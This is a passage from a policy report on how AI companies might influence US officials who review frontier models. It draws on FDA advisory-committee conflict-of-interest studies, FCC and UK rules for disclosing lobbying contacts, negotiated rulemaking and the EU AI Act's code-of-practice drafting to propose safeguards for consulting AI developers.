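In August a federal judge ruled that this was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the judge found that the government's entire rationale was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The Pentagon had first argued that Anthropic might have secret access to Claude once the military had installed it. It later accepted that the company had no such access and that Claude was no riskier than other AI models. Its only remaining claim was that officials could not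 trust a company that criticized them in the press.

The government's conduct also undercut the claim that it feared sabotage. Hegseth had considered declaring Anthropic essential to national security days before he called it a threat. Soon after the ban, Pentagon officials were still seeking a contract and wrote that the two sides were "very close". The judge held that the government had violated the First and Fifth Amendments and exceeded its powers under procurement law. She also confirmed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

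The ruling concerned a military contract, not the framework, and it does not show that anyone threatened a company that declined a model review. But every developer invited on 4 August knew what had happened to Anthropic and had watched the Commerce Department take two of the company's models off the market in June. Mondaq suggests that taking part may be close to compulsory, because a company that refuses risks damage to its reputation and closer national security scrutiny. A developer could therefore volunteer without any official making a new threat.

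The response to the cryptography request suggests that this pressure has limits. The NSA asked for a pause, and the companies restricted access to their findings but didn't announce a pause. Large developers may be better able to resist than small ones, since the government wants their models and they can afford a long lawsuit.

Pressure and capture can also occur together. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), Protect Democracy accuses the administration of setting companies against one another for favourable treatment. A company might give in to official pressure over how the military uses its models, then ask for early knowledge of the review rules or quick approval of its customers, which would give it an advantage over its rivals.

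### The missing evidence

The evidence best supports a limited conclusion: the secrecy went further than the order required, and it gave the invited companies an advantage. It does not establish why officials chose it. The following records would help:

| Missing record | What it could show |
|---|---|
| Notes of the May calls, with the drafts before and after them | Whether company leaders asked for the weaker review, and whether officials had already planned it |
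| Drafts and company comments from June and July | Which terms developers proposed, and which they opposed and lost |
| The framework's text | Whether it reveals how officials test models or mostly describes procedure |
| The invitation list for 4 August and the reasons for it | Whether officials left companies out because their models fell below the threshold, or for some other reason |
| Criteria for trusted partners, and the applicants refused | Whether officials chose partners for security reasons or as a favour |
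| Messages about companies that hesitated to take part | Whether officials threatened them or offered them something in return |

If officials kept a term that developers opposed, that would be evidence against capture. A seven-page text full of test methods would support the case for secrecy, while one that mostly listed deadlines and contacts would weaken it.

Protect Democracy's lawsuit could lead to the release of the framework's text and the names of the trusted partners. The group's narrowed request does not cover notes of the calls, the companies' comments on drafts or the reasons for the invitations, so even a complete win might not show the public who asked for the rules.

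## What studies show about industry influence on official advice

Nobody outside the 2026 talks has the records that would show how AI companies affected the framework. Researchers have much better evidence about drugs, because the Food and Drug Administration's committees usually meet in public, vote on particular products and disclose many of their members' financial ties. Researchers can therefore compare the votes of members with and without ties to the industry, and most measurements of industry influence on official advisers come from studies of this one agency.

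### Votes on drugs

*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie and colleagues, 2006) reviewed the agendas and transcripts of 221 FDA drug committee meetings from 2001 to 2004. At least one member or voting consultant declared a relevant financial tie at 73 per cent of the meetings. The FDA excluded members from a meeting because of their ties in only about 1 per cent of cases.

To compare ties with votes, the researchers identified 76 meetings with a yes-or-no question about a particular drug. They excluded unanimous votes and meetings at which nobody had a tie, since neither allows a comparison. In the remaining 23 meetings, members with any tie were about 10 per cent more likely to vote for the drug than members without one.

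Oddly, the clearest effect came from ties to the drug's competitors. The researchers checked this with a simulation that drew a random vote for each member with such a tie. The chance of a yes vote was the share of members without ties who had supported the drug at the same meeting. After 100,000 runs, the expected number of favourable votes was 29.5, but the members had actually cast 36.

Lurie's team suggested that people with ties to any drug company might be friendlier to the industry in general. The FDA might also have screened out the people closest to the sponsor, the company whose drug was under review. The team could test ties to the sponsor in only 11 meetings, too few to rule out a sizeable effect in either direction.

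*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Genevieve Pham-Kanter, 2014) used far more data, with 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. It also separated members with ties only to the sponsor from those who also had ties to its competitors. In the table, a figure above 1 means members with the tie were more likely to vote for the drug than members with no tie.

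| Member's tie | Lurie and colleagues (relative likelihood) | Pham-Kanter (odds ratio) |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | 0.74, not significant | 1.49 if the sponsor was the member's only tie |
| Competitor | 1.20 | No detectable effect |
| Both | Not tested separately | 1.16, not significant |
| Advisory board of the sponsor alone | Not tested separately | 4.97 |

The two columns use different scales, and odds ratios tend to make differences look larger. If half the members without ties support a drug, their odds of supporting it are 1 to 1. An odds ratio of 1.49 raises those odds to 1.49 to 1, or about 60 per cent support, and a ratio of 4.97 raises support to about 83 per cent. The Incidental Economist's *Doctors' Magical Thinking About Conflicts of Interest* puts the actual figure for advisory board members at 84 per cent.

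Pham-Kanter's result deserves more weight than Lurie's where they conflict, because her sample was much larger and she could look separately at people who worked with only one company. A scientist who advises several rival companies may have little to gain from the success of any one drug, or may simply be in demand. Pham-Kanter's data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Other researchers found little or no bias. The FDA commissioned Eastern Research Group to extend Lurie's work to more of its committees. The resulting 2009 study found no statistically significant link between financial ties and votes, according to *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (The Milbank Quarterly, 2016).

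*FDA Advisory Committees* (Golec and Cooper, 2015) reached a similar conclusion from more than 5,700 votes. It also tried to measure whether members voted correctly by comparing their votes with the FDA's final decisions and the stock market's reaction. Members with ties were about 40 per cent less likely than their colleagues to disagree with an FDA decision to approve a drug.

Golec and Cooper argued that removing members with industry ties might make committees worse. Comparing members' votes with the FDA's decisions is a weak test, because the agency considers the committee's vote before it decides. If the industry had also influenced the agency, members with ties would agree with it for that reason. The stock market is a more independent check, and by that measure members with and without ties were equally likely to be wrong.

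Both sides of this debate had interests in it. The centre that published Golec and Cooper's report accepts corporate donations, and a Pfizer lawyer sat on the board that reviewed the report. Lurie worked for Public Citizen, which had threatened to sue the FDA in 2001 over its disclosure of advisory committee members' financial ties. But both teams worked mainly from public records, so others can check their results.

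*Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (2019), a later version of Cooper and Golec's work, found a weak positive link between ties and votes for approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, but a negative link under a broader definition. *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (2026), a review of 18 studies, calls the evidence on members' votes mixed. Most ties probably affect votes slightly or not at all, while a close relationship with only the sponsor probably affects them more.

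These studies also describe a system that has since changed. Congress capped the number of conflict-of-interest waivers in 2007 and removed the cap in 2012, but waivers have stayed rare. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026) covers 17 meetings on opioids and related drugs between 2018 and 2025. The FDA sent 496 invitations to members, recorded 15 recusals and granted one waiver. GAO also found that the FDA withdrew its guidance in 2019 and does not publish how it decides whether a member has a financial conflict, so outsiders who can see the waivers still can't tell which ties the agency considered harmless.

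### When votes shift but no outcome changes

Lurie's team also found that removing every member with industry ties would not have reversed any vote they studied. Supporters of the FDA welcomed this as proof that its policies worked, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed*.

An invented vote shows how members with ties can behave differently without changing the result. Suppose 13 people vote on a drug, and three of them have ties to the industry. The ten without ties split 6 to 4 in favour, and the three with ties all vote yes:

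| | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 9 | 4 | Recommend approval |
| Without the three | 6 | 4 | Recommend approval |

All the members with ties supported the drug, compared with 60 per cent of the others. Without their votes, the margin falls from five to two, but the committee still recommends approval.

If the other ten members had split 4 to 6, the same three votes would have decided the outcome. The committee would have voted 7 to 6 for the drug with them and 6 to 4 against it without them. Whether bias changes results therefore depends heavily on how evenly the other members divide, and a study of a few dozen votes may contain hardly any close ones.

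In February 2005, just after the period Lurie studied, an FDA committee held a close vote on whether three painkillers, known as COX-2 inhibitors, should be on the market. Members who had received consulting fees from the drugs' makers cast 93 per cent of their votes in the drugs' favour, compared with 56 per cent among members without conflicts. Without the votes of the members with conflicts, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

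Lurie also found that excluding members with ties would have made the vote less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at eight, with no change at four. This is weaker evidence of bias than it appears, because removing almost any member from a committee that supports a drug reduces the margin. If two members leave a unanimous committee of 12, the vote goes from 12–0 to 10–0, even though the two agreed with everyone else. Up to half of the votes in this comparison were unanimously in favour.

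Subtracting votes also does not account for persuasion. If a consultant to the sponsor wins over two colleagues, the calculation removes the consultant's vote but still counts the other two. Lurie's team tested for this by checking whether committees with a larger share of members with ties voted more favourably overall. They found no relationship, although the sample was small.

### Speakers, patient groups and the agency itself

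The evidence is more consistent for public speakers, who address the committees but do not vote. Across the studies in the 2026 review, speakers with financial conflicts had 3.0 to 6.1 times the odds of testifying in a drug's favour. Lurie's team counted 47 cases in which a sponsor had flown a public speaker to a meeting.

At 161 meetings between 2015 and 2023, speakers who disclosed a conflict were 11 per cent more likely than other speakers to support the drug, according to research summarized by Mass General Brigham, a hospital network. This result is closer to the previous one than it appears, because most speakers support approval anyway. If 80 per cent of speakers without conflicts back a drug, tripling the odds of support raises the figure only to about 92 per cent.

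It is hard to know how much of this support resulted from company money. Among patients and relatives with personal experience of a drug, often from a clinical trial, 99 per cent supported approval. A patient who recovered in a trial would probably praise the drug even if the company had not paid for travel. The money may mainly affect which patients the committee hears from, since people whom the drug harmed or failed to help are less likely to be invited.

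The FDA also appoints patient and consumer representatives to its committees, partly to add views from outside the profession. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, looked up the organizations in which these representatives were active and their donors. At 38 per cent of 234 meetings between 2013 and 2022, at least one representative was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies. At about 11 per cent of the meetings, the donors included the sponsor of the drug under review.

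Kanter and Mankowitz measured how common these connections were but did not test whether they affected votes. A representative may never have dealt with the donor, and many of the roles the study counted may have been unpaid. Still, an agency that appoints a patient advocate to balance industry experts can end up with someone whose organization depends on the same industry.

The committees only advise, so companies could also influence the officials who receive the advice. Daval and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, studied 409 meetings from 2010 to 2021 and found that the FDA usually followed its committees' advice. When they disagreed, the FDA was more often the one favouring approval. It also consulted committees less often over that period. The FDA may have leaned further towards approval because of pressure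 from companies or patients, or because it saw better evidence after the meeting. Data on committee votes can't distinguish between these explanations.

*Promoting Agency Reputation Through Public Advice* (2010), by the political scientist Susan Moffitt, argues that the FDA seeks public advice from its committees even when it could decide alone, partly to protect its reputation. If a drug later turns out to be dangerous, officials can point to outside experts who examined the evidence in public. This fits a finding by Daval's team that when the FDA approved a drug after a negative committee vote, it usually did so without calling the committee back. A second public "no" would have made those approvals much harder to defend.

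### Who gets a seat

Feinstein and Hemel (2020), in *Outside Advisers Inside Agencies*, asked whether committees across the government meet the Act's fair balance requirement. They took a random sample of more than 1,000 members over 21 years and four administrations, and used their campaign donations to estimate their politics. Committees leaned left under Democratic presidents and right under Republican ones.

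Feinstein and Hemel then examined when 16 agencies created and convened committees. Agencies relied on policy committees more when the President's appointees and the career staff disagreed politically. For example, Democratic administrations used them more at the Pentagon, where the career staff are relatively conservative, and Republican administrations used them more at the EPA. They concluded that political appointees use committees as an alternative source of expertise when their own staff resist them.

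Donations are a rough measure of a person's views, and they record support for parties rather than ties to companies. A committee could match the President's politics whether or not it had industry members. The study is therefore better evidence about the officials who choose advisers than about the companies that supply them.

Doherty (2013) tested a different explanation with data on the creation and renewal of committees between 2001 and 2011. Her results supported the idea that agency heads set up expert committees in technical fields to get expertise cheaply, rather than to control staff with different politics. An agency head can have both motives. For example, a commerce secretary who knows little about AI and distrusts the department's career staff has both reasons to appoint a committee of developers.

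Balla and Wright argued in *Interest Groups, Advisory Committees, and Congressional Control of the Bureaucracy* (2001) that Congress can use advisory committees to keep an agency in touch with the interest groups that were active when it passed the law. If so, an industry's seats may reflect a bargain in Congress more than capture of the agency. Feinstein and Hemel's results are evidence against this as a general explanation, because committee members' politics followed the President's party rather than the party controlling Congress.

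*Closure and Capture in Federal Advisory Committees* (Karty, 2002) came closest to testing whether committees with more interest-group members are also more secretive. It compared committees by their share of members from interest groups, how they were created and how often they closed their meetings. The worst combinations of interest-group membership and closed meetings appeared in committees that Congress and agencies had created jointly, particularly some at the departments of Agriculture and Commerce. The evidence was correlational, and Karty warned that the findings might be particular to a six-year period in which the number of closed meetings had tripled. A subject that involves trade secrets may also lead a committee to close its meetings and attract members from industry.

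The trade committees are the best-known example of industry dominance. In February 2014 The Washington Post counted 566 members across the government's trade advisory system. Companies supplied 306 of them and trade associations another 174, so business held about 85 per cent of the seats. Members with security clearance could read confidential negotiating texts.

A count of committee seats measures access but not influence. Officials have good reason to consult companies, because companies know which foreign rules keep their products out. But officials cannot learn from a committee how a trade deal would affect people who are not on it, and the few members from trade unions and other organizations had to speak for nearly all of those people.

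### Why agreement proves so little

Feinstein and Hemel's evidence that administrations choose like-minded advisers is a serious problem for any study that infers influence from agreement between advice and decisions. Suppose the Commerce Department wants to drop a test for frontier models and appoints five advisers who already think the test is useless. They recommend dropping it, and the department does so. A researcher who compared the advice with the decision would find perfect agreement, even though the advice had no effect.

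The advisers might also be right. If the test wrongly flags half of all harmless models, the department should drop it, no matter who points that out. A researcher couldn't tell whether the companies misled the department or helped it without knowing how well the test works, and the developers may hold most of that information.

Kyle and Camara tried to separate bias from skill in *Experts and Financial Ties* (2016). They collected FDA committee members' degrees, fields and publications, along with the financial ties that members had disclosed in scientific papers or that companies had reported to the government. They then estimated how well each member could tell a good drug from a bad one, and how far the member leaned towards voting yes regardless of the drug's quality. Members with industry ties were better at judging drugs but also leaned further towards yes. Removing the ties would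 have changed the chance of a favourable vote only slightly.

Estimates like these depend on the statistical model's assumptions, since nobody can observe skill or bias directly. They still explain why excluding everyone with a tie has a drawback. Cooper and Golec found that the committees' overall expertise fell when Congress restricted members with conflicts.

Researchers have studied the FDA because it publishes transcripts, but it also has some of the strictest rules on conflicts of interest. An official and a company that wanted to hide a bargain would make it by phone, leaving no record for researchers to study. The modest effects found in FDA votes are therefore not evidence that influence is modest in private meetings.

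### Evidence about AI companies

No comparable record of votes exists for AI policy, so researchers have mostly relied on interviews and documents. The main interview study is *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), in which Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande asked 17 AI policy experts how companies influence US policy on general-purpose AI. The experts most often mentioned:

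- agenda-setting, or steering which problems officials work on (15 interviews);
- advocacy, such as lobbying (13);
- academic capture, in which companies shape research through money and access (10);
- information management, or controlling what officials learn (9).

In seven interviews, experts also mentioned the influence that companies gain from their status, and in seven they mentioned companies' influence on the media. These numbers show how many experts brought up a channel, not how often companies used it or whether it changed a policy. Seventeen people are also too few to represent everyone who works on AI policy, and experts who follow the subject closely may repeat one another's suspicions.

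The study is still useful for deciding where to look for industry influence. Agenda-setting came up most often, and it would be almost invisible in the kind of data that FDA researchers use. If companies persuaded officials to spend a year on cyberattacks and no time on job losses, they would have shaped the policy even if every later vote were honest.

More recent work has the same limits. In *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue that companies can use safety practices such as model evaluations to steer regulators towards voluntary standards that the companies control. They describe how this could happen but do not measure how often it does. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) deals with public comments, which, unlike closed briefings, leave a public record of companies' arguments.

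People on both sides of the debate over AI rules warn about capture. Dickinson uses it as a reason not to write laws specifically for AI. A few large companies gain a lot from a badly designed rule, while each member of the public loses little, so the companies have more reason to fight over its details. But the experts Wei's team interviewed worried mainly that companies would secure weak rules or none at all. The same imbalance could produce either outcome, so a legislature can't use it to decide whether to act.

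Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, treats company influence as a threat to stricter regulation and lists it among 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI. He considers it reversible, unlike the release of a catastrophically dangerous model. The paper makes an argument rather than measuring influence, and Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI.

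People can therefore use a charge of capture to attack a worthwhile rule. Suppose a large developer supports mandatory testing that costs $5 million per model. The developer's motives may well be selfish, because the cost would hurt a start-up far more. But the testing might also catch a model that helps people make biological weapons. The developer's motives are a good reason to check whether a cheaper test would work as well, but not to abandon testing.

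### Applying the drug studies to a few AI developers

Pham-Kanter's finding about people who work with only one company probably applies to AI. When officials ask a professor whether a developer's model is safe to release, they should worry more if the professor sits on that developer's advisory board than if the professor has a small research grant from each of five developers.

Her more reassuring finding, that ties to several companies did not bias votes, applies less widely, because ties to rival companies cancel out only when the rivals want different things. A drug committee usually judges one company's product, and a competitor may lose if the product succeeds. A rule on testing frontier models affects all the developers at once, and they may all want it weakened. In that case, each tie gives a professor who works for several developers another reason to oppose the rule.

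The evidence about patient groups probably applies to AI too. Researchers and non-profit organizations that study AI can depend on developers for grants, computing power or early access to models. An agency that appoints researchers or non-profit staff as independent advisers would need to ask about their organizations' funding as well as their own.

Bias in advice on AI will be much harder to detect. Lurie's team started with 221 meetings and could use only 11 of them to test ties to the sponsor. A committee of AI developers that met every month would take more than 18 years to hold 221 meetings. If it worked by consensus, it might not record individual votes. A study that found no bias among a few AI advisers would therefore be very weak evidence that none existed.

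The FDA's own scientists also review the clinical trial data before a committee meets, so a member with a conflict of interest has to persuade people who have seen the evidence. Most officials working on AI lack this advantage. When five developers advise officials who have not tested the models themselves, a misleading answer is much more likely to go unnoticed.

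## Safeguards used in other consultation systems

The Act does not require anyone to tell the public when a developer meets an official alone. A critic who gets a seat on a committee usually has less money than the companies and less access to their test results. Other consultation systems have rules for both problems, and some have run long enough to show how people get around those rules.

### Reporting private contacts

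The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, telephone networks and satellites, lets companies lobby its officials privately while it writes a rule, as long as they report each contact. The eCFR's *Permit-but-disclose proceedings* sets out the procedure:

- Anyone who argues a case in person or by phone files a memo within two business days. It names everyone who took part and summarizes the data and arguments, generally in more than a sentence or two.
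- Documents shown to officials go on file too. A company can ask to keep parts confidential, but it must file a redacted copy.
- The FCC lists new filings publicly, generally at least twice a week.
- For about a week before a vote, contacts are banned unless an exemption applies, for example because officials ask for them. The company must then report the contact the same day, and others have until the end of the next business day to reply.

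A rival or a consumer group can therefore read what a company argued and answer it while the decision is still open.

Before 2011, the FCC required a company to report a private conversation with the agency only if it raised something new. GAO's *FCC Management* (2009) reported that people who dealt with the FCC had complained to GAO about vague summaries and contacts just before votes. The FCC's *Commission's Ex Parte Rules and Other Procedural Rules* (2011) extended the duty to every such contact, required the names of those present, and gave the agency's enforcement staff the power to fine offenders. The FCC declined to ban private contacts because its staff needed the technical information that companies gave them.

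*Deliberative Rulemaking* (Wagner, West and colleagues, 2021) examined 48 FCC rules issued up to 2009 and found that more than half of the recorded private contacts took place after the comment period had closed. At an agency without a reporting rule, outsiders might never learn of such contacts. The study ends before the 2011 reform, so it can't show whether the summaries improved.

In an ordinary rulemaking, the duty to report begins only when the FCC publishes its proposal, so a company can help shape the proposal without filing anything. The lobbyist also writes the summary, although officials can ask for corrections. And a company with inside knowledge can choose when to lobby. GAO's *FCC Should Take Steps to Ensure Equal Access to Rulemaking Information* found that most filings in four case studies followed the rules, but that some lobbyists knew when votes would take place well before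 the public did.

Wagner and her colleagues found that companies were often on opposite sides of FCC rules, with broadcasters against satellite firms, for example. Each side has the money and the motive to read the other's filings. An AI regulator might lack this advantage. If all the frontier developers want the same test dropped, only their less well-funded critics have a reason to check the memos.

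Under the Cabinet Office's *Ministers' overseas travel and meetings* (2025), United Kingdom government departments publish a quarterly log of their ministers' meetings with outside organizations, giving the date, organization and purpose of each. They have three months after the quarter ends to do so. The Cabinet Office (2026) published its ministers' meetings for January to March on 25 June, so a meeting in early January was not made public for more than five months. Departments can leave out meetings that a freedom of information exemption would protect, and can describe a large roundtable by a collective name instead of listing who came.

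The logs are still good enough to show trends. Transparency International UK's *AI lobbying of ministers up eleven-fold since 2022* (2026) combined them with Scottish records and counted 42 AI-related contacts in 2022 and almost 500 in 2025. Part of the rise must come from AI being mentioned more often in conversations about other subjects. Of 103 Scottish contacts since 2022, 63 per cent involved arguments for more use of AI or more infrastructure for it, and 9 per cent dealt with its risks.

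That breakdown was probably possible only for Scotland, because Scottish lobbyists have to describe what they discussed. Their entries averaged 118 words in the second half of 2025, according to Transparency International UK, compared with 11 for the purpose column in the UK logs. "To discuss the industrial strategy" was among the most common UK descriptions.

Ministers do not have to log WhatsApp messages, emails or impromptu calls, and special advisers do not have to declare meetings with lobbyists. The Guardian reported in May 2026 that the Prime Minister's business aide had held 16 undisclosed meetings with large US technology companies. Entries can also be removed after they are logged. Corderoy and Geoghegan (2026), in *Government deletes record of Tony Blair meeting after Democracy for Sale questions*, describe a 2025 meeting between the former prime minister and the justice secretary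 that the government had logged as official business. After the journalists asked what the two had discussed, the ministry called the meeting party-political, and the entry was later removed.

### Open comment

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a US agency that wants to make a binding rule normally publishes a proposal, invites written comments from anyone and considers them before deciding. Courts can strike down a rule if the agency ignored a serious objection. This procedure generally does not apply to voluntary frameworks like the one for frontier models.

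*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, from November 2026, is the most detailed study of what commenters tell AI regulators. University of Washington researchers searched the Federal Register for requests for comment on AI and kept 40, from 10 agencies, that had led to a government response such as guidance or a report. They collected 13,698 comments, some through FOIA, and had 2,664 left after removing mass-campaign copies and anything under two pages.

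They then used a language model to extract every source that each comment cited. In a check against about 100 hand-labelled comments, the model found 81 to 90 per cent of the citations, depending on their form. The table compares each group's citation rate with that of businesses, for comments of equal length. A figure of 2 means twice as many citations as businesses.

| Commenters | All sources | Research articles | Legal sources |
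|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 | About 8 | No clear difference |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | No clear difference |
| Trade associations | 1.7 | No clear difference | 3.3 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Businesses mostly cited websites. They were no more likely than others to cite their own work. Of the 779 organizations, 38 made 55 per cent of all self-citations. These 38 were of several kinds, and only 10 were businesses. But about 64 per cent of the research that businesses cited from their own work had not been peer reviewed, compared with 39 per cent for universities.

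The study found little support for the idea that public comments alone let industry capture regulators through information, but its method could easily miss such capture. Wagner's argument was about volume, and the study holds length constant and leaves out attached reports. A developer that describes its own unpublished tests may cite nothing, yet those tests could be the information officials most need and can least check. The study also doesn't measure whether any comment changed a rule.

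Earlier research on other subjects suggests that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. Alexander Love's analysis of 854 federal rules, which the Washington researchers summarize, found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love thinks agencies cite comments they don't act on partly to protect themselves in court.

An agency can also settle the main questions before it asks for comments. Wagner and her colleagues found that informal talks with industry largely shaped EPA's rules on chemical testing before the agency published them. Only one individual commented on any of the 38 rules they studied. The federal workplace safety agency, by contrast, held hearings with cross-examination, took years over each rule and still faced lawsuits over most of them.

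### Bargaining over a draft

The Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990 is meant to make early bargaining public and include more people in it. An agency first decides whether a limited number of interests would be significantly affected and whether they could plausibly agree. It then announces the proposed committee in the Federal Register and gives people who feel unrepresented at least 30 days to apply for a seat. The committee normally has no more than 25 members, including at least one from the agency, and an impartial facilitator usually runs it.

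Consensus means that every interest agrees, unless the members choose another definition. If the committee reaches consensus, the agency normally publishes the agreed text as its proposal and takes public comments on it. The committee is an advisory committee under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, so its meetings are normally open to the public. The agency can pay the expenses of members who could not otherwise afford to take part.

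Supporters of negotiated rulemaking expected faster rules and fewer lawsuits. *Assessing Consensus*, a 1997 paper by the legal scholar Cary Coglianese, found little sign of either. EPA's negotiated rules took about 2.8 years on average, compared with about 3 years for ordinary ones, and opponents challenged six of the 12 in court. Philip Harter, who helped devise the procedure, replied that Coglianese had counted rules on which the parties never completed a real negotiation, and that many of the lawsuits were minor.

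In a study published in 2000, Laura Langbein and Cornelius Kerwin interviewed people who had worked on eight negotiated EPA rules and six conventional ones. Those who had negotiated said they learned more and were more satisfied with the outcome. Their answers suggest that negotiation has benefits that Coglianese's measures of time and litigation would miss, though people who spend months reaching a deal may be inclined to think well of it.

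Requiring unanimity gives a lone consumer group a veto, which is far more power than it has on an ordinary committee. It also gives each company a veto, and a company that prefers no rule can refuse to agree. The agency may then write its own proposal, but this prospect discourages companies from blocking agreement only if they believe the agency would do it.

A second danger is that the agency promises too much. In a 1996 case, companies that processed student loans said an Education Department official had promised to accept whatever they agreed on. Judge Richard Posner refused to hold the department to any such promise, which he said sounded like "an abdication of regulatory authority to the regulated".

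### Paying for the other side

The FDA gives consumers a slight formal advantage on many of its drug committees, because the consumer representative can usually vote and the industry representative cannot. But one vote rarely decides the outcome, even when the representative's group takes no drug company money. A lone representative also has no staff to help answer company scientists.

To address the shortage of staff, California lets consumer groups claim the cost of their lawyers and experts when they take part in cases before the state's utilities regulator. A group qualifies if it would otherwise face financial hardship and it made a "substantial contribution" to the decision. The utilities pay and recover the money from their customers.

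A group has to finance its own work until the regulator decides how much to pay it, which favours established organizations. The state auditor reported in 2013 that the regulator's awards generally complied with the law but were often late. The regulator also judges whether a contribution was useful, so groups may hesitate to criticize it. The FTC ran a similar programme for its own rulemakings from 1975. Businesses complained that the programme mostly funded groups that agreed with FTC staff, and Congress restricted the payments in 1980.

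Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite wanted to go further. In *Responsive Regulation*, published in 1992, they started from an awkward fact about regulators. Officials and companies often get better results when they know each other, make allowances and deal with each other for years, but the same conditions make capture and corruption easier. Their solution, which they called tripartism, was to give a public-interest group three powers:

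1. to see all the information the regulator has;
2. to sit at the table when the regulator and the company make a deal;
3. to sue or prosecute under the same law as the regulator.

Suppose a developer would save $10 million if officials overlooked a failed safety test. If nobody else can see the result, the developer has to win over only the officials. A deal with them alone is worth much less when an outside group has the same file and can go to court, because the developer then has to win over that group too.

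The developer might capture the public interest group too. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed letting other groups compete for the role, so that one that had become too friendly could lose its place. They also recognized that a zealous group might block compromises that would leave everyone better off. Their argument is theoretical, and full access to the regulator's files would be hard to grant for frontier AI, because some of those files would explain how to use a model in an attack.

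### Drafting the European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, puts duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. A voluntary code of practice gives them one way to show that they comply. The European Commission's AI Office organized the drafting, which began in September 2024. It appointed 13 independent academics and other experts as chairs and vice-chairs, and they wrote the text.

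Nearly 1,000 companies, researchers, civil society groups and others joined a plenary, which divided into four working groups. The chairs published three drafts before the final version of July 2025. Participants could comment in writing on each draft, with two weeks to respond to the first. Model providers also had their own workshops with the chairs, and the AI Office promised to share the minutes with the plenary.

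Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two organizations that monitor lobbying, objected to the workshops in an April 2025 report, *Coded for privileged access*. They said providers could discuss the drafts directly with the people writing them, while most civil society groups had to submit questions in large online meetings and vote for the ones they wanted answered. They argued that this access had helped weaken the code. For example, the third draft moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the list of risks that providers must assess to a list of optional ones.

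The Commission replied that everyone had been able to take part through the same channels. It had also explained that providers had separate sessions because they would have to apply the code. That is a good reason to ask providers how a test would work in practice, but the sessions gave them more access to the drafters, even though everyone had the same right to send written comments. The minutes would make up for this only if they were detailed enough for critics to respond to what the providers had said.

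Neither side could prove what effect the workshops had. The change on discrimination fits the complaint, but the chairs may have had their own reasons for it. The final code did not satisfy every company, since Meta refused to sign it and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Outsiders could at least compare successive drafts of the code, which they cannot do for the American framework.

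### Separating experts from interested parties

The AI Act also creates two standing bodies, an advisory forum and a scientific panel. The forum includes large and small companies, civil society and academics, and the Act requires a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests. The panel consists of experts who must be independent of AI providers and who publish declarations of their interests.

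Under the EU AI Act, the scientific panel can send the AI Office a formal alert if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the Union. The Commission can then demand documents from the provider or evaluate the model, and it can appoint panel members to carry out the evaluation. The advisory forum can give its opinion but cannot raise a formal alert.

This division avoids a problem American agencies face when they put a developer's executive and a professor on the same committee and call both experts. It does not solve the shortage of independent people who understand the largest models. The panel also has to go through the Commission to get information from a company, so it depends on officials who may not want a dispute.

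Rules of this kind came partly from complaints about the Commission's expert groups, which advise it on new laws and policies. Emily O'Reilly, who as European Ombudsman investigated complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry into the groups in 2014. The following year she called for binding rules on balanced membership, better checks on people appointed as independent experts and fuller publication of the groups' work.

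The European Commission rewrote its rules on expert groups in 2016. It now publishes declarations of interests for people appointed in a personal capacity, and organizations that represent interests must join the EU's lobbying register before they can become members. Emily O'Reilly, the European Ombudsman, welcomed the changes when she closed her inquiry into the groups in 2017, but still wanted their discussions to be more open. The rules apply only to bodies that the Commission treats as expert groups, so officials can get the same companies' advice with fewer conditions by inviting them to a workshop.

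## Consultation designs for frontier AI developers

Officials consult frontier developers for at least four purposes: to learn facts and hear about incidents, to get advice on rules, to find out what a model can do in classified areas such as cyberattack, and to work out how to test models. In 2026 US officials pursued most of these through the same kind of private talks, although no single format suits them all. A phone call works well for reporting a break-in but poorly for deciding which companies a rule should cover. A public committee can debate the rule, though it can't examine a secret benchmark.

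An agency could separate the four tasks as follows, mostly without a new law. The time limits are suggestions, except for the seven days' notice of meetings, which the Act already requires.

| Task | Who attends | What officials publish, and when | Conflict rule | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and incidents | One company and technical officials | A log entry within two business days; sensitive details after six months | Officials with a financial interest in the company or a rival stay out | The agency's incident team |
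| Advice on rules | A chartered committee | Drafts seven days before each meeting; minutes within 30 days; written reasons with the final rule | Every member publishes financial ties; the conflict statute covers independent experts | The agency head |
| Classified capabilities | Government testers and a few cleared outside experts; the developer answers questions, then leaves | Experts' names and the general method at the start; an unclassified result within six months | No shares in, pay from or large grant from any frontier developer | A named official who does not negotiate with the company |
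| Technical standards | Anyone with relevant skills, including small and open-weight developers | Every draft and comment, and test data where safe | Participants disclose ties; nobody scores an employer's model | The Commerce Department's testing centre |

### Facts and incidents

A developer's staff should be able to phone an official at any hour to report that an intruder has copied part of a model. The Act does not apply to that call, and any rule that delayed it would be dangerous. Difficulties arise when the caller also gives policy advice, such as recommending that the government drop one of its tests.

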